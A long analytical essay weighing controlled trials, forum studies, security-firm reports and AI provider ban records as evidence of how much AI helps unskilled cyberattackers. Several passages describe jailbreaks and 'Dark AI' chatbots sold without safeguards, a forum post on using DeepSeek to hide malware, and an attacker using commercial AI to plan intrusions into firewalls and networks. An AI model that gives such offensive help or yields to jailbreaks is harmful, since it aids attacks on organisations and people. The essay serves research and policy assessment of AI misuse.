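# Controlled trials and criminal communities as evidence of how much AI helps unskilled attackers

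## What trials and field observation each measure

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to work out how much AI helps people with little technical skill to attack others. Most of this work concerns attacks on computer systems, while separate research concerns biological weapons. The evidence comes from controlled trials and field observation. In controlled trials, experimenters give AI to some participants and withhold it from others. Field observation covers real offenders, using the forums where they talk and trade, investigations of attacks, and AI companies' records of customers who misuse their models.

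Three 2026 papers reached different conclusions. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums and found that AI had hardly lowered the barrier to entry. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which most effects were small enough that chance could have produced them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) drew on the AI company Anthropic's records and reported that more low- and mid-skill attackers were using the company's models in live operations. All three findings can be right because they concern different quantities and different months. The forum posts stop in December 2025, the trial ended in January 2026,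 and Anthropic's records run to March 2026.

### Uplift and the control group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than they would have done without it. The idea rests on a general account of cause and effect in statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect of a treatment *t* on a person *u*, relative to some alternative *c*, as a difference between two results:

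Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Here Y_t(u) is the person's result with the treatment and Y_c(u) is that person's result under the alternative. If someone would complete six steps of a hacking exercise with a chatbot and four without, her uplift is two steps. Nobody can observe both numbers, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Once she has worked through the exercise with the chatbot, she knows the answers, so a second attempt would not show what she would have managed unaided.

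The average uplift across many people is easier to get at, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages:

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

The two averages on the right can come from different people, so an uplift trial randomly assigns participants to work with or without AI. Random assignment does not depend on talent, patience or prior knowledge, so in a large enough sample the two groups are similar in all of these, and a gap between their scores that is too wide for chance is evidence that the AI made the difference. Observing people who chose to use AI does not ensure that the groups are similar. If the forum members who use AI were already better programmers, a gap between them and everyone else could reflect skill they already had rather than help from the AI.

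Averages can hide gains for some individuals. Suppose that among a hundred people, AI turns five failures into successes and, by giving bad advice, turns five successes into failures. The average uplift is zero, yet five people can now do something they could not do before. That might matter little for a tutoring programme, but it may be the most important result for attacks, where a handful of people can do a great deal of damage. A statistically insignificant average also does not establish that AI has no effect, since a small trial can easily miss a moderate one.

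Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists with experience of uplift trials. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they call "uplift" a misnomer because some trials find that AI does not improve people's performance. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that OpenAI has also used the term for the change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

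The control group works without AI but usually has ordinary internet access. The measured effect of AI depends as much on what this group can use as on what the AI group can use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who tested novices on biology tasks, define uplift as enabling people to do better than "with internet-only resources". The laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* made the same comparison with 153 novices. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole procedure, against 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. This result measures what AI adds to the web, and the AI group might have looked much better against people with no reference material.

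Some trials restrict the control group to basic searching, while others provide human experts or alternative software, according to the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed. The right choice depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A company about to release a model may want to know what the model adds to the AI that attackers can already get, including models that anyone can download. A government estimating the total effect of AI needs a control group without AI, which becomes harder to arrange as AI features spread through everyday software.

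### Unskilled attackers and the market that supplies them

An unskilled attacker is a person with harmful intent and little technical training. Forum users call such people "skids" or "script kiddies" because they run scripts that others wrote. Researchers cannot ordinarily recruit these attackers for trials, so they use novices instead, meaning participants with little training in the task.

Skids have been around as long as the web, and an economy has grown up around them. According to Hughes and colleagues, cybercrime in the 1980s and early 1990s was the work of a very small number of fairly skilled people who built their own tools. Larger communities formed as the public came online, and newcomers learned by using tools they barely understood. Sellers began charging for these tools, and then for helping confused customers set them up. They later began selling the result instead of the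 tool, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service. For example, a customer can pay a "booter" to knock a website offline without using the attack software themselves.

Cybercrime has since split into specialised trades. Some groups break into systems and sell the access, while others rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Website templates, fraud scripts and working code are sold, or given away once they are less useful. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters only marginally to most of this business. A bigger obstacle to growth is the tedious work of administration, managing customers, and turning the proceeds into spendable money while the police and banks try to prevent it.

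The choice of control group matters because, for many unskilled attackers, the realistic alternative to asking an AI for malicious code is to buy some. A participant with a browser and no criminal suppliers does not have that option, so a trial could find real uplift over the open web at a task for which forums already sell a cheap solution. An attacker can also want something that nobody has packaged for sale, in which case buying is not an alternative.

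### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot only answers, so its user has to copy the code, run it, and come back with any error message. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and carries out many steps itself. Developers train the model to produce instructions in a fixed format, such as an order to read or write a particular file. Software around the model executes each instruction and returns the result, and the model then issues the next one, until the job is finished or stuck.

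A novice using a chatbot has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong, while one using an agent may only need to install it and state a goal. After the RAND trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises solved by finding a hidden string of text on a practice system) to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Participants in the trial had used chatbots and had almost never finished the harder challenges.

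### From capability to harm

Studies often conflate four quantities: what an AI model can do alone, what a person can do with it, how many offenders adopt it, and how much harm results. The RAND agent test measures almost entirely the first, and the trial that preceded it measures the second, but neither included any offenders.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to the common practice of treating a model's success on hacking tasks as direct evidence of danger. Their example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. Experiments had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but phishing reports to the FBI's complaints centre did not rise notably between 2022 and 2023. An industry group that counts such attacks recorded a sudden drop in 2023, which it attributed to the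 closure of a service that offered free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that phishers were probably never limited by their ability to write emails, though they acknowledge that slow adoption of language models would also explain the figures.

For the later part of the chain, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way to keep the pieces apart. They break the risk from a given type of attack into four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

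expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 2 per cent chance of success and $5,000 in damage per success. The expected damage is $1 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3 per cent, the damage rises to $1.5 million. If AI instead attracts another 2,000 attackers of the same ability without changing the success rate, the damage rises to $3 million. An uplift trial could detect the higher success rate but not the additional attackers, however large or well run the trial was. Murray and colleagues estimated the four factors for nine types of attack and found that none dominated. But their figures come from the judgement of experts and of language models imitating experts, and they advise against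 basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The main kinds of evidence fall on the chain as follows.

| Evidence | What researchers can observe | Where it bears on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model or agent | Tasks it completes with little or no human help | What a model can do alone |
| Uplift trials | Scores of people with and without AI | What a person can do with it |
| Forum studies | What offenders tell one another about AI | Take-up, and how useful offenders find it |
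| Incident reports | How an attack unfolded and what it cost | Harm, one case at a time |
| Provider data | What customers asked a model to do before the company banned them | Take-up among the users a company catches, with glimpses of harm |

Each kind of field evidence has its own gaps. Hughes and colleagues did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime with AI. The forums they studied represent one demographic among cybercriminals, and they concede that the people who use AI most effectively may have little reason to post about it. Investigators who reconstruct an attack can often tell what the intruder did, but they may struggle to tell whether a script came from a chatbot or a forum.

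Provider data, an AI company's own records of accounts that misused its models, gives a closer view of actual misuse because the company can read the requests. But the sample is selective. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had detected and banned, chosen because there was enough detail to classify what the users had done. This excludes people who escaped detection or used another company's model. The records also don't show what the same users would have achieved without AI, so they can't yield a figure for uplift. They can show other changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, on a later Anthropic report from September 2026, sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Lower costs could let each attacker make more attempts without improving anyone's ability.

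AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protections once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Many of those levels refer to uplift, which is how much the model increases what people can do. A developer that misjudges uplift may release a model with too little protection, or restrict one that adds almost nothing to what attackers can already buy.

### Three kinds of validity

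Validity is how well a study supports the conclusion people draw from it. Paskov and colleagues group the difficulties of uplift trials under three kinds of validity.

A study has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In a capture-the-flag challenge, participants score by finding hidden text. A thief in a company's network also has to avoid notice and find a buyer for the stolen data, so a high score is at best a partial measure of the ability to commit the crime.

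Internal validity concerns whether a study isolates the cause. If a third of the control group secretly use a chatbot at home, the gap between the groups narrows and the trial understates uplift. One interviewed specialist expected more such cheating than in a drug trial, where patients without the drug probably cannot get it.

External validity is the extent to which a trial's result holds outside the trial. Student volunteers who give up after an afternoon may be a poor guide to what an offender would do with months to spare and a need for money.

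Increasing a trial's external validity tends to reduce its internal validity. A trial that runs for weeks and lets people work at home is more like real offending, but it gives the control group more chances to use AI and the developer more time to change the model during the trial. Field evidence includes real offenders but has no control group, so any claim about what AI caused depends on an argument about what would have happened without it.

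## The case that AI has done little for unskilled criminals

In March 2026, Hughes, Collier and Thomas published the fullest case that AI has done little for unskilled criminals. They study cybercrime at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, and treat it as an industry of small and medium-sized technology businesses. They accept that criminals use AI, but dispute that it has let many people do things that used to need a skilled hacker. "Don't panic" is their main advice to companies, governments and police.

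### How the forum study worked

The posts come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. It holds more than 100 million posts from general hacking forums and from sites on narrower subjects such as stolen accounts, cheating in video games and romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for thirteen terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and took the whole thread wherever a post matched. This gave them 808,526 threads. They then discarded threads that began before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. A good part of this sample has little to do with AI, because the search terms also included common words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single match could bring in a long thread.

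In its press release *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh gave a larger figure, saying that the researchers had "analysed a dataset of 100 million posts". On a second page, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, the university used the heading "Analysing 100 million cybercrime-related posts". That number is the size of the whole archive, which the researchers searched by keyword. They then sorted 97,895 threads by computer and read a much smaller number themselves.

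The researchers sorted the threads with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, 11 of which the researchers judged to be about AI. Many threads did not fit any group of at least ten and were left ungrouped, including 43.7 per cent of those on the six AI boards of one forum in the archive. The counts for the AI topics are therefore too low, although they can still show a trend if the ungrouped share stays fairly steady.

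Two of the researchers then coded 3,203 threads by hand, noting themes as they came up. They drew 300 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics. They found the other 2,603 by asking a language model to pick out threads about using AI to write code. One of the two then read more than 20,000 more discussions.

The language model also labelled threads in which somebody described getting past an obstacle with AI's help, and it gave 106 threads that label. When the researchers checked, they found that the model usually identified threads about AI coding correctly but almost always chose the wrong label within that category, so they did not use the label counts. The study therefore has no count of the cases that matter most for uplift. Hughes and colleagues base their claims about beginners on their own extensive reading and their judgement of which accounts were credible.

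### Dark AI

The AI topics stayed small, never exceeding 100 threads a month. Several of these topics had nothing to do with breaking into computers. Forum members discussed how chatbots would change web search, how to resell OpenAI credit, and, from mid-2025, whether they would lose their day jobs in programming to AI.

The researchers use "Dark AI" to mean chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, and often as retrained on criminal material. WormGPT is the best known. These products drew a lot of interest, mostly from people who wanted free access or liked to speculate about the future of hacking. Some posted conversations to show that the chatbot would discuss crime, usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of a beginner learning to hack, or building a working tool, with one of these products. When one much-publicised chatbot left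 the market, people who said they were its developers conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest declined after early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. By late 2024 they were complaining that a jailbreak seldom worked for more than a week.

In an earlier study, *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues collected 212 malicious applications built on language models between February and September 2023. Sellers offered 14 of them as commercial services, and the rest were freely available projects. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service but received nothing. WormGPT nevertheless took in more than $28,000 in two months, which is good evidence that people wanted such a tool but poor evidence that it helped them.

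Lin and colleagues found that two of the other services, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, could write malicious code that compiled and passed VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus programs. They concluded that people with limited technical skill could now produce complicated attacks. But the researchers, who were computer scientists, wrote the requests and tested the results themselves. A beginner who receives the same code still has to set it up, get it onto somebody's machine and work out why it fails.

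The forums in CrimeBB are open to anyone, so the dataset might have missed better-informed criminals. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied 21 forums, ranging from HackForums, which is popular with beginners, to communities that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. A search for discussions of AI misuse between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, from which they selected 163 conversations for close reading. They found that members were increasingly curious about AI but unsure whether it worked, how it would affect their businesses, and whether using it would expose them to the police. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which reported on the study, WormGPT accounted for 26 per cent of product mentions. Many of the products resold access to a mainstream model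 with a jailbreak prompt attached, and buyers argued with sellers about quality.

Dupont and colleagues chose these conversations because they dealt with AI misuse, so the study cannot show how common such talk was. It does show that scepticism extended beyond the beginners' forums. The researchers compared their findings with a standard theory of how innovations spread, in which a few enthusiasts adopt first, respected early adopters follow, and the majority waits for proof. Under that theory, widespread early doubt is normal and does not predict whether the majority will eventually adopt the innovation.

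### Coding help and agents

Forum members who could already program were more positive. One had spent an hour trying scripts from the web to download and sort his email, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. Hughes and colleagues report that most such accounts concerned ordinary jobs or hobby projects. In the criminal uses they saw, the AI similarly helped with routine parts of a program and the user checked its work.

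Beginners struggled to check the code that chatbots wrote. One member warned that people who do not understand code "won't know what part of the code broke", so they cannot ask the chatbot to fix it. Another posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from Microsoft's antivirus software. An experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst would only need to work an hour a day. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

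They also found almost no discussion of using agents to run the practical side of cybercrime, such as setting up servers, managing botnets or turning stolen money into cash. Nobody on these forums was selling such a service. This part of the evidence depends most on when it was collected, and the main sample ends in December 2025.

### Where criminals did adopt AI

AI had caught on in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume. Some forum members fill websites with text to attract visitors from Google and earn advertising revenue. Google's AI summaries had reduced that traffic, and the members responded by using language models to produce more pages. One described having a model turn each entry in a directory of local doctors into sentences, which gave him hundreds of pages that Google would be less likely to filter out for having too little content. Others sold AI-written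 e-books. Members often earned no more than a few hundred dollars a week and still spent hours copying, pasting and editing.

Operators of social media bots used AI to make automated accounts behave less predictably so platforms would not notice them. Romance scammers used it to write messages, generate pictures and get fake accounts through identity checks. One user said he answered victims with a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, held live video calls using a synthetic face. Others traded in sexual image abuse. In 2023, one seller offered to turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes for $1 each, or $75 for 90.

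Buying such an image takes no skill, which limits how far the case extends. Hughes and colleagues argue only that AI has done little to help unskilled people hack, not that it has done little to help them hurt others. They consider AI-assisted harassment of women a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

### Why AI would change so little

Hughes and colleagues attribute these findings to the economics and culture of the criminal underground, but some parts of their explanation are better supported than others.

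A chatbot has to compete with the pre-made tools and rented services that unskilled attackers already use. Forum posts indicate that pre-made scripts still dominated the market in 2025. Malicious AI services were cheaper, however. Lin and colleagues found that they cost between $5 and $199 in 2023, against $399 from a traditional malware seller. The traditional seller provides a finished program, whereas a chatbot may not produce one. If AI tools became reliable at those prices, ready-made malware would lose some of its advantage.

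Help with code also does little about the larger obstacles of administration and money laundering. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) counted AI terms in nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum, and matched each community to a stage of fraud. Of roughly 373,000 posts and comments up to January 2026, 0.30 per cent contained one of the terms. The hacking community produced 62 per cent of those mentions. The communities for getting past banks' defences and laundering money produced eight mentions between them, out of nearly 17,700 posts and comments.

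Sundriyal and colleagues left the bare word "AI" off their list, so the real share is higher, but the omission applies to every community and should not create so wide a gap between them. Their claim that AI "saturates" the communities where members trade knowledge seems too strong, given that the share on the hacking board was about 1 per cent of posts. Their figures do support the claim that members talked about AI mainly in connection with technical work and hardly at all with moving the money.

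This part of the explanation could also weaken the conclusion, because if administration is the real obstacle, an AI that handles it would matter a great deal. Hughes and colleagues make this point and note that legitimate companies are putting much of their investment into these tasks.

Newcomers to hacking want company as well as information. They join forums to meet people, share jokes and earn a reputation, and technical skill carries prestige even where it no longer earns much money. A chatbot can explain a technique but provides none of this. Forum members complained bitterly when others posted AI-written replies, and one objected that forums are "inherently human". This is a believable description of people on forums, but anyone content to learn from a chatbot has less reason to join one.

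Returns also fall as more people do the same thing. If a thousand spammers each use AI to publish ten times as many pages but the number of visitors stays the same, each page earns a tenth of what it did, and the spammers are no better off. Hughes and colleagues saw signs of this in romance scams. Community members said that potential victims had grown suspicious of automated messages or had started relationships with chatbots instead. One seller of sexual content was advised to advertise that the woman in it was real and to charge more.

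Saturation limits what criminals earn, but not necessarily how much victims suffer. Ten times as many scam messages waste more people's time and may deceive more of them, even if each scammer makes less. The saturation argument does not apply to attackers who want to cause damage and do not care about profit.

All of this rests on an inference from what forum members did not say. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI were giving beginners real abilities, somebody would be boasting about it or selling guides, as people did with search spam. But they also read a gradual decline in talk about automated article-writing as a sign that the method had started to work well, so by their own account people can go quiet about a method after it starts working.

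### Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe the most and least disruptive futures they think plausible. They call the more disruptive one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a Japanese animated series. In it, agents do most of the work that criminal services now divide among many people, and a single person can run the equivalent of a gang. People still do some of the work, because the tools break and the police and technology companies respond. Groups also fight harder over shared resources such as hijacked computers.

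The lower one, "Vibercrime", takes its name from vibe coding, which means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it. In it, skilled criminals work somewhat faster but spend part of the time they save checking the code. The barrier to entry may fall enough to bring in more beginners, who sell poor products they do not understand and cannot maintain. The organisation of cybercrime changes little.

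Vibercrime therefore already includes some uplift for unskilled people. Hughes and colleagues saw traces of both futures in their data up to the end of 2025, but concluded that even the lower one might overstate what had happened so far.

They later extended the study to 10 July 2026, nearly doubling the sample to 175,290 threads. Discussion matching their search terms must have grown quickly, unless the archive itself expanded. They read 575 threads for this update. They report that from January 2026 forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did. Members also began to discuss agents, mainly for dull administrative jobs and for running bots. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful from the tools.

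Between the 2025 and 2026 samples, the case changed from saying that unskilled criminals had hardly taken up AI for technical work to saying that the underground has taken it up widely but only people with existing skills benefit. One pattern in the new threads fits the second claim less well. Members would announce finished software they had built with AI, then complain that they could not make money from it. This supports the view that business is the main obstacle. But if some of them could not have written the software alone, AI did help them program, even though they still lacked customers.

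### What security firms report

Security firms watch the same forums, often with better access than academics have. They also sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to make those threats sound serious. As a warning from outside the industry, Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report from MIT's business school. It claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware was AI-enabled, and experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

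Much of what the firms reported in 2026 agrees with Hughes and colleagues. In *AI in the underground*, Sophos described experimentation, unproven claims, doubt, and fear that AI would take work from people who write malware by hand. Only a limited number of the criminals it observed had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. ReliaQuest found that criminals mostly traded access to existing models, because building a good offensive tool is expensive and the results are unreliable.

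Sophos also recorded activity that is missing from the 2025 forum data. In March and April 2026, its researchers found several adverts for tools with AI features, including a chatbot for making malware and an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a well-known hacking tool, that could connect to Claude. They had not tested any of the claims, and they noted that sellers use AI as a marketing label. They also saw more adverts from criminals looking to hire or partner with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. These adverts suggest that using AI well had become another skill that criminals hire for, since there would be little reason to pay a specialist if anyone could get good results from a chatbot.

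The sharper disagreement is with Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). The report describes the market as volatile and full of hype, and finds that current products under the WormGPT name share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models. These findings are more credible because a firm that sells security has little to gain from reporting them. But the report also concludes that AI lowers skill barriers and widens the range of people who can carry out criminal tasks.

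Most of Rapid7's examples involve fraud, such as phishing messages in fluent local language, forged documents, translated conversations with victims and scam scripts. Hughes and colleagues also found AI in use for deception, so the two accounts agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest. They do conflict on hacking, because Rapid7 states that script kiddies use WormGPT products to generate working exploits. The article describes what the products offer and how sellers promote them, but it gives no case of a beginner using one to break into a system. Rapid7's analysts say there is little evidence that KawaiiGPT, a free or very cheap chatbot aimed at novices, offers anything beyond basic AI functions.

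Group-IB made the strongest opposing claims, in a press release for a white paper on "weaponised AI". The company said AI had become core infrastructure for criminals and sellers were making sophisticated attacks accessible to novices. It reported a 371 per cent rise since 2019 in dark-web posts containing AI keywords. It also identified at least three sellers of Dark AI, who charged $30 to $200 a month and had more than 1,000 customers between them.

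Much of that rise comes from starting the count in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Group-IB also reported that replies to AI posts peaked at more than 300,000 in 2023 and numbered 298,231 in 2025. By that measure, interest was flat over the two years in which the models improved most.

Group-IB's raw counts also do not conflict with the academic ones. Group-IB counted 23,621 opening posts about AI in 2025, or about 2,000 a month. Hughes and colleagues' first keyword sample averaged about 2,600 threads a month. The comparison is rough because the forums and search terms differ, but both searches found a lot of discussion. Hughes and colleagues then read several thousand of the threads and found few in which AI had helped a beginner to hack. Group-IB's customer numbers show that people pay for Dark AI, as they did for WormGPT in 2023, but not what the buyers managed to do with it.

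## The case that unskilled attackers are already gaining

Several companies that investigate attacks or run AI models have reached a less reassuring conclusion than Hughes and colleagues. They say AI already does work that unskilled people could not do themselves. On this view, people no longer have to master a method before using it against a victim, and their lack of skill has become a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

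### The firewall campaign

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the best-documented case. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the product.

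In several organisations the attacker got past the firewall into the internal network and copied the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup systems, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware. AWS did not report any ransomware or estimate the damage. The number of victims is probably below 600, because some organisations appear to have lost control of several firewalls.

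The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands. They once gave a service the full layout of a network they had already entered, along with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach machines they had not yet been able to access.

AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but could not fix a failed attack or improvise when a network differed from the AI's plan. Their notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed off access. When they met good defences, they moved on to an easier target.

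AWS could see all this because the attacker left plans, stolen data and source code unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. Investigators could read the AI's plans alongside the attacker's notes on trying to follow them, so the evidence of both low skill and heavy AI use is unusually good.

There is no such evidence about what the same person would have managed without AI. AWS judged that a campaign of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team, but this is an expert's estimate that nobody has tested. Parts of the campaign needed little skill anyway. Trying common passwords on exposed login pages is an old method, and much of the later work relied on free tools that other people had written. AI seems to have helped most with connecting these tools and sorting what they collected, which let one person work through hundreds of targets. In Murray and colleagues'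 terms, it probably increased the number of attempts much more than the chance of success against a well-defended network.

Amazon sells AI services and security products, and the article recommends several Amazon products. But it also describes the attacker's failures in detail, and most of its advice concerns ordinary precautions such as better passwords and a second login check. Amazon would have had little reason to include either if it only wanted to alarm its customers.

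### A year of banned accounts

One case cannot show whether such attackers are becoming more common. Guru and colleagues looked for a trend in the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The company had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, the attacker's aims at successive stages, from scouting a target to damaging it.

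The dataset contains 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. But an observation means only that somebody used the model for a technique, which may not have worked on a victim.

Most of the activity was preparation. Some 560 accounts (67 per cent) used the model to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for "lateral movement", or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Four-fifths of the users had misused Claude Code, so the sample is mainly people with access to an agent. In the forum evidence for 2025, by contrast, members hardly discussed using agents for crime.

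Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, warning signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of enabling the requested harm, and access through an agentic coding tool or a programming interface |
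| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. If someone with clear criminal intent uses a capable model to write working malware, but Anthropic finds no victim, the account might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and zero for impact. The total is 60 under addition and zero under multiplication. Addition suits Anthropic's purpose because it wants to notice this person before there is a victim. The score ranks cases by how much they should worry defenders, but it has the drawback of not predicting whether an attack will succeed.

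### Why the scores rose

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 per cent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily.

The change in people's requests supports that reading. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and use for automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while malware development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. Attackers seem to have shifted towards using AI later in their operations, once they were inside a network. Guru and colleagues add that the attackers were moving towards riskier work without becoming more skilled themselves.

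But these changes are small compared with the rise in scores, and the typical number of techniques stayed at 16. The position of the medium-risk boundary may partly explain the difference. Most accounts were below it in the first half of the year and above it in the second, so it must lie near the middle of the range, where a moderate general increase moves many accounts across. If scores in both halves followed a bell curve of the same width, the average would need to have risen by a little under 0.6 standard deviations. That would be a real change, but a smaller one than a 1.7-fold increase suggests.

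Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting live intrusions during the year, the accounts it banned would look more dangerous even with no change in how its customers behaved. The requirement for detailed records could have had a similar effect, since a long session with an agent probably leaves more to analyse than a few questions to a chatbot.

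The scoring method could also have produced some of the increase. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same request could score higher when made to a newer, more capable model. The model would then be offering more help, but the higher score would not show that attackers had achieved more with it. Agentic tools and programming interfaces also score highest by design, so scores would have risen if Claude Code's share grew during the year. Guru and colleagues give that share, 80 per cent, only for the year as a whole. Any such effect was probably modest, because they found no significant difference in overall risk between people who used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only agentic tools.

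The study provides less support for another conclusion, that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Its evidence is a change in the proportion of risky accounts within a selected sample. That proportion could rise even if the total number of attackers stayed the same or fell.

### Does skill still matter?

The study's most important result about unskilled attackers is that technical skill correlates only weakly with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and what remained, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

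Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It concludes that AI can now carry out work inside a network for people who lack the technical knowledge to do it themselves.

That may be right, but this sample would likely show a weak correlation even if skill still mattered a great deal. A beginner who asked for malware, could not get it to run and gave up would probably have left too little detail to be included. The beginners who remain are the ones who got furthest, so they resemble the skilled users more than most beginners do. In the same way, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player, but among professionals it is a poor guide to who scores most.

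The sample may also lack the most skilled attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, and infers that the data understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Their absence would also narrow the range of skill in the sample and make skill look less important than it is.

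The measure of skill may also be inaccurate. Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, partly by how much expertise the work required. A beginner who gave an agent a difficult task could therefore receive a high grade for the agent's work. This would tend to strengthen the correlation, because difficult tasks are often dangerous too. Random grading mistakes would weaken it, and the published figure doesn't show how far these errors cancel out.

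Even with a perfect measure of skill, a professional who would have succeeded without AI and a beginner who would have failed without it could both score 60, although AI would have helped the beginner much more.

The study's strongest evidence that unskilled attackers are gaining is that more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live operations. If AI only helped these users write malware they could not deploy, few of them should appear at that stage. But Guru and colleagues do not say how many there were, or how many of the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement belonged to people with little skill. Those numbers would be better evidence about the barrier to entry than the overall rise in risk is.

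### Lone operators and criminal crews

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual operations at much greater length, covering cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on cyber operations defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and assesses it by speed, scale and depth.

Anthropic's definition of uplift is broader than the one used in trials. If someone attacks ten times as many victims without becoming more capable, Anthropic would count the additional harm as uplift, but a trial that gave participants a single target would miss it. The firewall campaign shows why it helps to separate the three qualities. The attacker reached hundreds of devices, but AWS described what they did inside victims' networks as "shallow".

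The most striking case of a person working alone is that of a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause. In the spring of 2026, they targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. They stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors. They took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions.

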